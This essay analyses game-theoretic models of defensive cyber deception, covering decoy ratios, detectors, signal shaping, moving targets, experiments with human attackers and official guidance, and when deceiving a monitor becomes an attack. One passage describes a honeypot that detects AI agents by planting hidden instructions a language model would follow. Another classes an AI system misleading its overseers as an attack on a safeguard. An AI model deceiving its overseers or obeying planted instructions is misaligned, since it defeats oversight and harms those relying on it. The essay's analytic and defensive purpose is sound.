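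Suppose the defender makes every system look busy, and the adversary gets an alarm from 90% of the decoys and 30% of the real systems. After an alarm, the adversary should attack if 15 × 0.3 (1 − p) > 22 × 0.9 p, which holds when p, the share of decoys in the network, is below 18.5%. Below that share, the adversary attacks everything and ignores the detector. If the defender instead makes every system look quiet, the alarms come mostly from real systems, and the adversary should attack after an alarm if the share of decoys is below 67.2%. Above that share, it attacks nothing.

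Between 18.5% and 67.2%, there is no pooling equilibrium, because the adversary's choice would depend on the alarm and some systems could then do better by changing their appearance. Both sides therefore randomise. When there is no alarm, the adversary always attacks busy systems and never attacks quiet ones. When there is an alarm, it attacks one in six busy systems and five in six quiet ones. As a result, it attacks real systems 75% of the time and decoys 25% of the time, however the defender presents them.

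If 30% of the systems are decoys, the defender makes real systems look busy 89% of the time and decoys look quiet 53% of the time. These figures follow from the condition that the adversary must be indifferent after an alarm. The paper's printed formulas do not satisfy this condition for the example, but calculating from the condition reproduces the proportions of 91% and 47% in a case that Pawlick plots in slides for a 2018 conference. Pawlick notes in the slides that other models attribute such partial honesty to a penalty for lying or to the receiver's limited reasoning, whereas in this model it comes from the leak.

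The table gives the defender's payoff for 100 systems.

| Decoys among 100 systems | No detector | Detector (90% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −850 | −850 |
| 30 | −550 | −470 |
| 50 | +50 | −300 |
| 70 | +30 | +30 |

With 50 decoys, the detector ruins the deterrence, as one would expect. With 30, the defender is better off when the adversary can test for decoys. A detector leads the adversary to spare a quarter of the real systems instead of attacking everything, which benefits the defender more than watching the extra attacks on decoys would. The adversary gains too, from 390 to about 620, because it hits far fewer decoys. Pawlick and Zhu had already found numerically that detection can help a deceptive defender, a result they call surprising.

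In this example, a defender who wants full deterrence now needs 123 decoys instead of 41 to protect 60 real systems, an increase by a factor of β/α = 3.

The type of error a detector makes also matters. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if the share of false appearances it catches is larger than the share of true ones it clears. They prove that, if the adversary gains equally from correctly guessing either type of system, an aggressive detector leads the defender to present at least half of its systems truthfully, while a cautious one leads it to disguise at least half. In their simulations, the adversary did best when the detector missed false appearances and flagged true ones at the same rate.

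### Decoys among working controllers

In the game with a detector, the defender can deter attacks by making real systems look idle. A plant cannot do this, because a pump controller has to send commands whenever the pump needs them, even if this makes it look attractive to attackers. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixes the behaviour of the real devices and lets the defender choose only the number of decoys and how busy they look. Its numerical example uses these payoffs.

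| Device the adversary attacks | Adversary | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Real, busy | +30 | −40 |
| Real, quiet | +10 | −20 |
| Decoy, busy | −110 | +15 |
| Decoy, quiet | −20 | +5 |

The defender's gains from decoys are net of costs. Each decoy costs 5 to maintain, and making it look busy costs another 80.

Suppose there are 100 real devices and half of them are busy at any moment. The defender needs 50 × 30/110, or about 14, busy decoys to make attacking a busy device unprofitable, and 50 × 10/20 = 25 quiet decoys to do the same for quiet devices. With these 39 decoys, which make up 28% of the network, the adversary attacks no quiet devices but still attacks 80% of the busy ones. If it attacked fewer, keeping decoys busy would no longer be worthwhile for the defender, and the adversary could safely attack busy devices again.

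The defender's average loss per real device is then 17.9, compared with 30 without decoys. More decoys would only increase maintenance costs. With fewer than about 12% decoys, the adversary attacks everything. Xu and colleagues prove that the best share of decoys is always at one of these two thresholds, which the defender can calculate from the payoffs. If the real devices are busy more than 79% of the time, the lower threshold is better, and the decoys gather information but don't deter attacks. When the real devices are busy 85% of the time, for example, the defender's loss is 33.5 with the best share of decoys and 37 with none.

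They also simulated two sides that start without knowing each other's strategy. In every round, each side chooses its best reply to the other's past behaviour, and the adversary estimates how often the decoys look busy. In the first simulation, with half of the devices busy, play settled at the predicted equilibrium after about 10,000 rounds. In the second, with 85% busy, the adversary spares quiet devices according to the text, but the reported loss of 33.5 fits only an adversary who attacks every device, as the theory predicts.

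The model contains no physical process, although the paper's title refers to cyber-physical systems. Its plant differs from an office only in the payoffs, which Xu and colleagues chose for illustration, and in the fixed behaviour of the real devices. A real intruder would also make far fewer than 10,000 attacks, and the simulated adversary knows the share of decoys from the start.

### When to switch a deception on

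A decoy may not fool the same intruder twice. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *When to Deceive*, take the strict view that an intruder who has recognised a technique never falls for it again. On this view, the defender has a small stock of single-use techniques and has to decide when to use each one.

In one model, an adversary moves through five stages, from a company's public web server to the developers' server that holds the valuable asset. At each stage it tries to advance, then updates its belief about whether a deception is active based on whether it succeeded. The model counts a deception as useful only while that belief stays below a threshold. A basic technique, such as a misleading banner, lowers the chance of advancing by 10 percentage points, and a better one, such as decoy files, by 20. The defender works backwards from the last stage, comparing at each point the value of keeping the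 current technique with that of switching.

When the defender could switch techniques once in ten stages, the best plan was to activate the better technique at the first or second stage. Switching to the basic technique at the third stage did worse. With two switches, the calculated timing worked better than equal intervals. Switching reduced the adversary's chance of reaching the asset by 25% to 50% compared with never switching. However, the defender's expected payoff fell as the adversary's stay grew longer, whatever the number of switches, and a stock of single-use tricks will run out against an intruder who stays for years.

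The simulation models an office network, and the effect of each technique is assumed. The approach could apply to a plant, where a decoy controller is also most useful before the intruder has learned how real controllers behave.

### Hiding when a satellite is watching

*STARDIS* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a satellite with very little computing power to spare. The satellite can scan for intruders only when its other work leaves room, so an efficient schedule is predictable. An adversary who intercepts the satellite's telemetry could attack when no scan is running.

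The satellite first works out the best schedule for its tasks. It then sends a signal about its spare capacity, following a rule that the ground station has computed in advance and that the adversary may know. To keep the signals close to the truth, a constraint limits the average of −log q to a budget C, where q is the probability the adversary assigns to the true state after a signal. With two equally likely states and natural logarithms, a signal that is wrong one time in twenty uses up a budget of 0.2.

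The satellite can also predict when the radio link will be poor. The adversary will probably miss signals sent at those times, so the satellite keeps them truthful and saves its deception budget for when the adversary is likely to receive the signal. In simulation, with a budget of 0.2, this cut the adversary's expected payoff by more than 35% compared with no deception. The reduction was 13.1% greater than with a rule that ignored the state of the link.

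The comparison flatters the method, because "no deception" here means that the adversary sees the whole schedule. The defender in the model aims to make the adversary's best expected payoff as small as possible. Since the two sides want opposite things, no signal can achieve that better than silence, and the satellite reveals information only because the constraint forces it to. Xiao and colleagues also offer a proof that each signal lowers the adversary's expected payoff or leaves it unchanged, but a signal cannot lower the expected payoff of an adversary who reasons correctly. The timing idea does not depend on this proof. An operator who has to publish some telemetry should be most careful with it when the link is clear.

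### Signals about a moving asset

The defender can also move the asset the adversary is looking for, such as a program that could run on any of several machines, but this takes time and bandwidth. In *A Signaling Game Model for Moving Target Defense*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues ask whether the defender should say anything about where the asset has gone.

In their example, the asset starts on the first of three machines. The adversary can attack one machine, losing 1/3 for doing so and gaining 1 if the asset is there. The defender loses 1 if the adversary attacks the machine holding the asset, and also loses 1.5 times the square of the probability of moving it.

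| Defender's plan | Adversary's reply | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never move | Attacks the first machine | 1 |
| Put the asset on each machine with probability 1/3 | Stays away | 0.667 |
| Keep it in place half the time and say nothing | Attacks the first machine | 0.875 |
| Keep it in place half the time and send signals | Attacks the first machine a quarter of the time | 0.625 |

With the signals in the last row, a quarter of the time the defender leaves the asset where it is and admits this. Otherwise it places the asset on one of the three machines at random and sends an uninformative signal. Each machine is then equally likely to hold the asset, so an attack would gain nothing on average. The defender accepts a sure loss a quarter of the time because it saves more by moving the asset less often. Feng and colleagues prove that signals would not help if the cost of moving were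 proportional to its probability.

This is also a model of a computer network. A plant can move a control program to another machine, but the valve it controls stays where it is.

### Do people behave like the model's adversary?

The adversary in these games weighs every probability correctly. Deterrence by decoys is especially sensitive to this assumption. In the example with 60 real systems and 41 decoys, an adversary who mistakenly attacks everything loses only 2, but the defender's payoff falls from +60 to −395.

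In *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, Yang and Zhu (2025) discuss two biases that could produce such a slip. Base-rate neglect leads people to ignore how common something is, such as decoys on a network. Confirmation bias leads them to stick to a first belief despite contrary evidence, which would help a defender whose decoy has already convinced the intruder. In a simulation based on data from human participants on a cyber range, a practice network for attacks and defences, well-timed deception improved the defender's total reward by at least 40%.

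In the Tularosa study, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues recruited more than 130 red teamers, specialists whom organisations hire to attack their own networks, and had them try to break into a simulated office network. The experimenters varied whether decoys were present and whether they mentioned deception to the participants. This gave four groups, including one that heard about deception but faced no decoys.

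In the main comparison in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021), the group that faced decoys and knew about the deception differed most from the group that had no decoys and no warning. The warning therefore did not cancel the effect of the decoys. This only partly supports the theory that deception can work on an informed adversary, because the participants knew that there might be deception but not how many decoys there were or how the defender used them. In *When to Deceive*, Yang and Zhu conclude from the same study that different techniques delay an attacker at different stages and for different lengths of time.

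Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues tested the equilibrium prediction in an online game. Each participant plays an employee who wants to steal data from one of six computers, two of which are monitored by security analysts. After the participant picks a computer, a message may warn that an analyst is monitoring it. The participant can then attack, or withdraw and earn nothing. Every monitored computer produces a warning, and so do some unmonitored ones. The rate of false warnings is set so that the expected gain from attacking after a warning is zero. This rule has the same structure as the two-thirds rule for the exposed plant, and theory predicts that participants will withdraw after every warning.

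In *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (2020), Cranford and colleagues report that participants attacked far more often than perfect rationality predicts. The team could reproduce this behaviour with a model of a player who judges each choice by the remembered outcomes of similar choices. A player who has once ignored a false warning and won will tend to ignore the next one.

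At the plant that is exposed on 60 days out of 100, such behaviour would raise the number of successful attacks under the two-thirds rule from 20 towards 60, the number with no reports. The rule loses much of its value against such people, but in this example it is never worse than giving no reports.

Cranford and colleagues propose adapting the signals to each player's experience. Gonzalez (2019) argues more broadly that honeypots are of questionable value when defenders never move them, because attackers can often discover a fixed arrangement easily. The game's participants were recruited online and played for small sums, so the size of the effect may be different for professional intruders. Neither experiment involved a physical process.

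### What industrial decoys attract

Decoys that imitate factories and waterworks have drawn real intruders. Trend Micro, a security company, ran a fake factory with real industrial controllers for seven months in 2019 and described the results in *Caught in the Act* (2020). Most of the intruders were ordinary criminals, who used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, commit fraud or demand a ransom.

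A later case came closer to sabotage. Forescout, another security company, reports in *Anatomy of a Hacktivist Attack* (2025) that a pro-Russian group called TwoNet broke into its decoy water treatment plant in September 2025. The intruders tampered with the operator's control screen and then, not realising the plant was a decoy, boasted publicly that they had attacked a real utility.

These cases show that a decoy plant can occupy unskilled intruders and record what they do. They are weaker evidence about an adversary such as the Dragonfly group, which allegedly spent years gathering information on its targets. A decoy on the open internet mainly attracts people searching for any exposed machine, and a patient intruder would have time to test whether the decoy's process behaves like a real one.

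Some visitors to decoys are now AI agents. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research built a decoy server containing hidden instructions that a language model would tend to follow but a person or an ordinary script would not. They also measured how quickly each visitor answered. In the first three months, they recorded more than eight million attack attempts and identified eight possible AI agents. Such agents were new then, so that count is no guide to their number now.

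An automated adversary can run every test on every device. If its detector is right 95% of the time about both real systems and decoys, full deterrence would take about 778 decoys for the 60 real systems in the earlier example. Against such an adversary, a defender would probably do better with a few convincing decoys than with many cheap ones.

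## Deceiving an intruder and deceiving a monitor

A decoy controller misleads an intruder, but someone with the same skills could mislead the plant's operator, a safety inspector or a neighbouring utility. The equations for shaping signals are the same whoever is deceived, so whether a deception defends a system or attacks it depends on other facts.

### The same formulas with the roles exchanged

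In their 2019 framework, Sayin and Başar point out that whenever two sides have different interests and only one is informed, the informed side has power over the other's perceptions and decisions. Information in a control system flows from sensors to controllers, so whoever controls a sensor has this power. In the framework, the defender uses it against an intruder.

Sarıtaş, Dán and Sandberg (2020), in *Passive Fault-tolerant Estimation under Strategic Adversarial Bias*, give the same power to an adversary. In their example, a power grid's control centre collects voltage readings from sensors near people's homes and has to keep the voltage within an allowed range. A household with solar panels could sell more electricity if the centre believed that the voltage was lower than it is. Let x be the true voltage, u the centre's estimate and b the amount by which the household would like the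 estimate to fall short. The losses are

control centre: (x − u)²

household: (x − u − b)².

The operator who had to drain a tank before a repair, and wanted to leave 10 centimetres in it, had the loss (x − u − 10)². The adversary at the drain valve had the loss (x − u)². The two losses have the same form, but the operator is a defender misled by an adversary, while the adversary at the valve was misled by the defender.

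Both defenders also move first. The tank's operator commits to a signalling rule, and the control centre commits to a method for turning reports into estimates. Sarıtaş and colleagues argue that the centre should assume the adversary knows this method, because an algorithm, unlike a cryptographic key, is not a secret.

Suppose the voltage is equally likely to be anywhere from 220 to 240 volts, and the household wants the estimate to be 4 volts too low. The centre can limit the estimates it will use. Adding 4 volts to every report would not help the centre, because a household that knows about the correction can allow for it.

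| How the control centre treats the reports | Centre's average squared error | Household's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Takes them at face value | 16 | 0 |
| Ignores them and assumes 230 volts | 33.3 | 49.3 |
| Uses only the estimates 225.8 and 234.2 | 15.7 | 18.3 |
| Uses any estimate from 224 to 236 | 11.7 | 8.5 |

Both sides do better when the centre allows more estimates, within suitable limits. If the household wanted to understate the voltage by 10 volts (half the range) or more, the centre would do best to ignore its reports.

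If the sender is a plant's defender instead of a household, and the receiver is an intruder instead of a control centre, every number in the table stays the same. But the first row, in which the sender gets exactly what it wants, becomes the best outcome for safety instead of a danger. Sarıtaş and colleagues warn that a biased estimate could distort electricity markets, or hide an unsafe state until failures spread across the grid.

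### Five questions about a deception

The two cases differ in who the people are and what they are responsible for.

| Question | Signals shaped against an intruder | A household that understates its voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Who is entitled to the information? | The operator, not the intruder | The control centre |
| Who sends, and who receives? | The defender sends to the intruder | The household sends to the control centre |
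| Which function gets worse? | An attack | A safeguard |
| Do accountable people know the signalling rule, and can they see the true state? | Yes, if the operator chose the rule and has another source | No |
| Who bears the cost of error? | Mainly the intruder | Everyone on the same part of the grid |

Whether a monitor is entitled to information depends on what the information is and how it will be used. A grid operator needs the voltage at a house, but not a record detailed enough to show when the residents shower. A household that blurs such a record may be defending its privacy, while one that lowers its voltage reading is hiding a hazard.

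Identifying the sender and the receiver shows who knows the truth, and therefore who can be held to account for a false signal. It doesn't distinguish deceiving an intruder from deceiving a monitor, because either side can both send and receive.

The people accountable for the system's safety, such as a shift supervisor, a plant manager or a regulator, need to know its true state as well as the rule. Under the two-thirds rule, half of the "protected" reports are false. If exposure means that a safety system is down, a repair crew that trusts such a report may start work without protection. A crew that knows the rule avoids this mistake but learns only that the system is equally likely to be protected or exposed, so it has to find out the true state from another source before starting work.

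The table doesn't include intention because a defender who wants to stop an intruder can still weaken a safeguard that protects the crew. The people who get hurt may not be the ones who chose the deception.

### Hard cases

#### A sensor that also blurs the operator's view

Sayin and Başar's design sends an honest controller the same reduced signal that an intruder would receive, so it withholds information from a party entitled to it. In simulations, this left the control cost of normal operation almost unchanged in some cases and nearly doubled it in others.

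The design is easier to justify when the plant can also be observed without the shaped signal. In the 2018 model by Sayin and Başar, a separate detector looks for intruders using the true state and a noisy record of the commands. Only the controller, which an intruder may have taken over, has to rely on the shaped signal. At the town's water tank, staff could read a gauge on the wall, and the float could trigger its alarm directly. If the alarm used the shaped signal instead, the defence would make the alarm less reliable.

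But an intruder can also look for the second view. Sayin and Başar keep the true state out of the sensors so that nobody can steal it there. If a detector holds the true state, an intruder could steal it from the detector instead, so the operator has to protect the detector at least as well as the controller.

The remaining difficulty is that the defence can harm people who had no part in choosing it. A water company can accept a less steady pump for the sake of security, but if this lowers the pressure in people's homes, the company should at least put the trade-off to whoever regulates its service.

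#### False data that reaches a neighbouring grid operator

Electricity flows between neighbouring grids, so their operators need each other's measurements. Suppose one operator suspects that an intruder is listening on a link and alters the readings it sends there, which also go to the neighbour's control centre. The neighbour's engineers are entitled to accurate data and don't know the readings have been altered. If the readings lead them to overload a line, their customers could lose power. In defending its own grid, the first operator has unintentionally attacked its neighbour's monitoring.

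It can avoid this by sending the neighbour true readings over a separate link. If there is only one link, it can explain the rule to the neighbour. Explaining a committed rule tells the adversary nothing new, because the design already assumes that the adversary knows it. A deception that depends on secrecy, such as the extra feedback that spoils a learning intruder's data, becomes riskier with every person who hears about it.

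The neighbour still cannot recover what the signal leaves out, so the defender should include the neighbour's needs in the design. This can involve only a small trade-off, as with the accuracy requirement in the z and t example.

#### A company that hides data from its regulator

Suppose a chemical company removes the dangerous peaks from the tank pressures it reports to a safety regulator. When the regulator finds out, the company says that hackers might read the regulator's files and use the peaks to time an attack.

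The threat may be real, but even if the company calls the deception a defence, the regulator is entitled to accurate figures, the deception weakens the inspection, and the people who live near the tanks bear the risk. If the problem is that reports might leak, the company can encrypt them, deliver them by hand or ask the regulator to store them more securely, without falsifying any figures.

Some concealment is acceptable. The company may publish a vague account of its security while giving the regulator a full one. It may keep its decoys secret from the public, as long as an inspector who counts the controllers learns which ones are real. The regulator may accept coarse reports, such as "below the limit", if it set that reporting rule itself and can inspect the underlying records.

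#### An insider who is both operator and adversary

An employee may be entitled to some of a company's information and steal the rest. *A Practical Guide to Adversary Engagement* (2022), by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, gives the example of a company that fears someone inside is stealing its research. The company fills folders with fake test results and puts them where a snooper would look, such as the chief executive's private file space. As with any decoy, every access deserves a review. Employees who are doing their jobs lose nothing, although one who opens a folder out of curiosity will have to explain why. MITRE notes that decoys for insiders have to be much more realistic than those for outsiders, because insiders know what the real systems look like.

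A saboteur who also operates the water tank is harder to deal with. The town depends on him to act on the true level, so a false level would make him dangerous even when he means no harm. It would also be unlikely to fool him, because he can look at the tank himself. Private readings like this were enough to defeat the best signal in the z and t example.

Controls that involve no deception suit this case better. NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025), a draft standard for contractors who hold sensitive but unclassified government information, includes dual authorisation, which means two qualified people must approve an action. The draft applies it to wiping storage media and deleting backups, to protect against insiders and against outsiders with stolen credentials. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and weighing the risk of delay where staff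 must act immediately to protect the public. At the tank, raising the maximum level could require two people, but one person should be able to close the inlet valve in an emergency.

The insider might even be the engineer who maintains the signalling rule. He could change the rule to hide his own sabotage and then explain any strange reading as part of the deception. A plant that uses shaped signals therefore needs two people to approve each change to the rule, and a log that neither can edit.

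#### AI systems and their overseers

Judged by the same questions, an AI system that misleads its overseers falls on the attack side. The overseers are entitled to know what the system is doing, the deception weakens a safeguard, the people accountable for the system do not know the signalling rule, and others bear the consequences if something goes wrong. An overseer who tests an AI system with a staged task is more like a decoy's owner, provided that the people accountable for the system know about the test.

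### What official guidance asks for

NIST treats defensive deception as an ordinary security measure. Its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), includes a control for decoys (SC-26), which are components that attract attacks so that the organisation can detect, deflect and study them. Another control (SC-30) covers concealment and misdirection techniques that confuse and mislead adversaries. An optional addition to SC-30 is to present realistic but misleading information about the organisation's security, for example through a decoy network that seems to run outdated software.

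NIST asks organisations to isolate decoys so that malicious code cannot spread from them to real systems, and says that they may need to consult their lawyers before using them. It also warns that concealment can make a system more complex and harder to manage. This is a drawback by the catalogue's own standards, because NIST advises keeping systems simple so that they have fewer vulnerabilities.

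Decoys have since appeared in NIST's rules for contractors. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), the final version of the draft that covers dual authorisation, replaced a 2021 edition in May 2026. It includes a requirement for decoys, according to *NIST SP 800-172 Revision 3 Final*, a summary by the security firm Petronella Tech. *NIST SP 800-172*, a guide by another firm, The Art of Service, advises contractors to coordinate any disinformation with the government agency concerned and to plan it so that it does not mislead authorised users.

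MITRE gives more detail on how to run a deception. Its main safeguards are these.

- The defender acts only on its own network and never breaks into the adversary's.
- Managers and lawyers help to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable.
- Written rules of engagement list what may and may not happen. For example, they can forbid letting an intruder use the decoy network to attack others on the internet.
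- Certain events, which MITRE calls gating criteria, stop or pause the operation without debate. One is a point at which the team can no longer guarantee safety.
- Staff watch for collateral damage in near real time, and one named person has the final responsibility for safety.
- A friendly team attacks the decoy environment before it goes live, to check that the monitoring works.

These safeguards mostly concern what an intruder might do from inside a decoy. Shaped sensor readings create a different risk, because the plant's own people and machines act on them. A false pressure reading goes further than the misleading information in SC-30, which concerns an organisation's security. An operator who uses such readings needs at least one more rule, that no safety function or person on duty should depend on a shaped signal alone.

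One control in NIST's catalogue, SC-37, already provides a way to carry out such a rule. It covers out-of-band channels, which are separate from the ones that carry routine traffic and include direct access to a machine on site, a physically separate network and even the post. An intruder who compromises the routine channel does not automatically compromise these. NIST also advises making each channel as trustworthy as the functions that rely on it require, so the channel that carries the true water level to the operator needs stronger protection than the one that carries the shaped signal.

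Misleading material can also reach people other than the intruder. One technique NIST mentions involves misleading information about the controls in external systems that adversaries are known to target. Customers and business partners may rely on the same information. MITRE's restriction to the defender's own network is safer, but a thief can still carry false data out of it. MITRE counts this as an advantage because the data may spoil the adversary's later operations, though it is no longer an advantage if the thief publishes the data and outsiders believe it.

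### Trust in the data

MITRE complains that Americans see deception as inherently dishonest, and wants defenders to "normalize" it. One objection is that people can act quickly on a reading only because they seldom have to ask whether it is genuine. Once a plant's staff know that some of its data are false, they may hesitate over a real alarm or dismiss it as part of the deception. MITRE counts such doubt as a benefit in adversaries, because those who expect deception "must question everything on your network", but staff who expect deception have the same reason to doubt.

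In the voltage example, the control centre's estimates become less accurate when it suspects an honest household. Suppose the centre uses only two estimates. If it knows that the household is honest, the best ones are 225 and 235 volts, and the average squared error is 8.3. If it thinks that the household might want to shift the estimate by up to 20 volts in either direction, Sarıtaş and colleagues show that it should keep the two estimates closer to the middle, at 228.3 and 231.7 volts. The average squared error for an honest household then rises to 19.4, although its reports are as accurate as before.

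The centre's suspicion can hurt the adversary too. A household that wants the estimate to be 4 volts too low has an average loss of 18.3 if the centre knows this and 32.8 if the centre has to guess. With two estimates, the adversary prefers the centre to know its bias as long as the bias is below about 8 volts. This result surprised Sarıtaş and colleagues.

Advocates of deception can reply that authorised staff keep a channel that carries accurate data, so only intruders have a reason to doubt what they see. This argument is convincing for decoys, because adding them doesn't change the data that the real systems report.

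The reply is weaker for shaped sensor signals, because the honest controller has to use them. It holds only if the true channel is independent of the shaped one and staff are used to consulting it. Staff who have read the wall gauge twice in five years will not think of it first when the alarm sounds. The operator cannot protect everyone's trust simply by opening the true channel to all, because wider access also gives an intruder more ways in.

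Some people entitled to the true readings will not be on the list of authorised staff. Contractors, firefighters and neighbouring utilities may need the plant's data at short notice. Accident investigators may need it years later, when nobody remembers which readings the sensors had altered. A plant that alters its signals should therefore store the true readings alongside the altered ones, label both, and keep a dated copy of each signalling rule.
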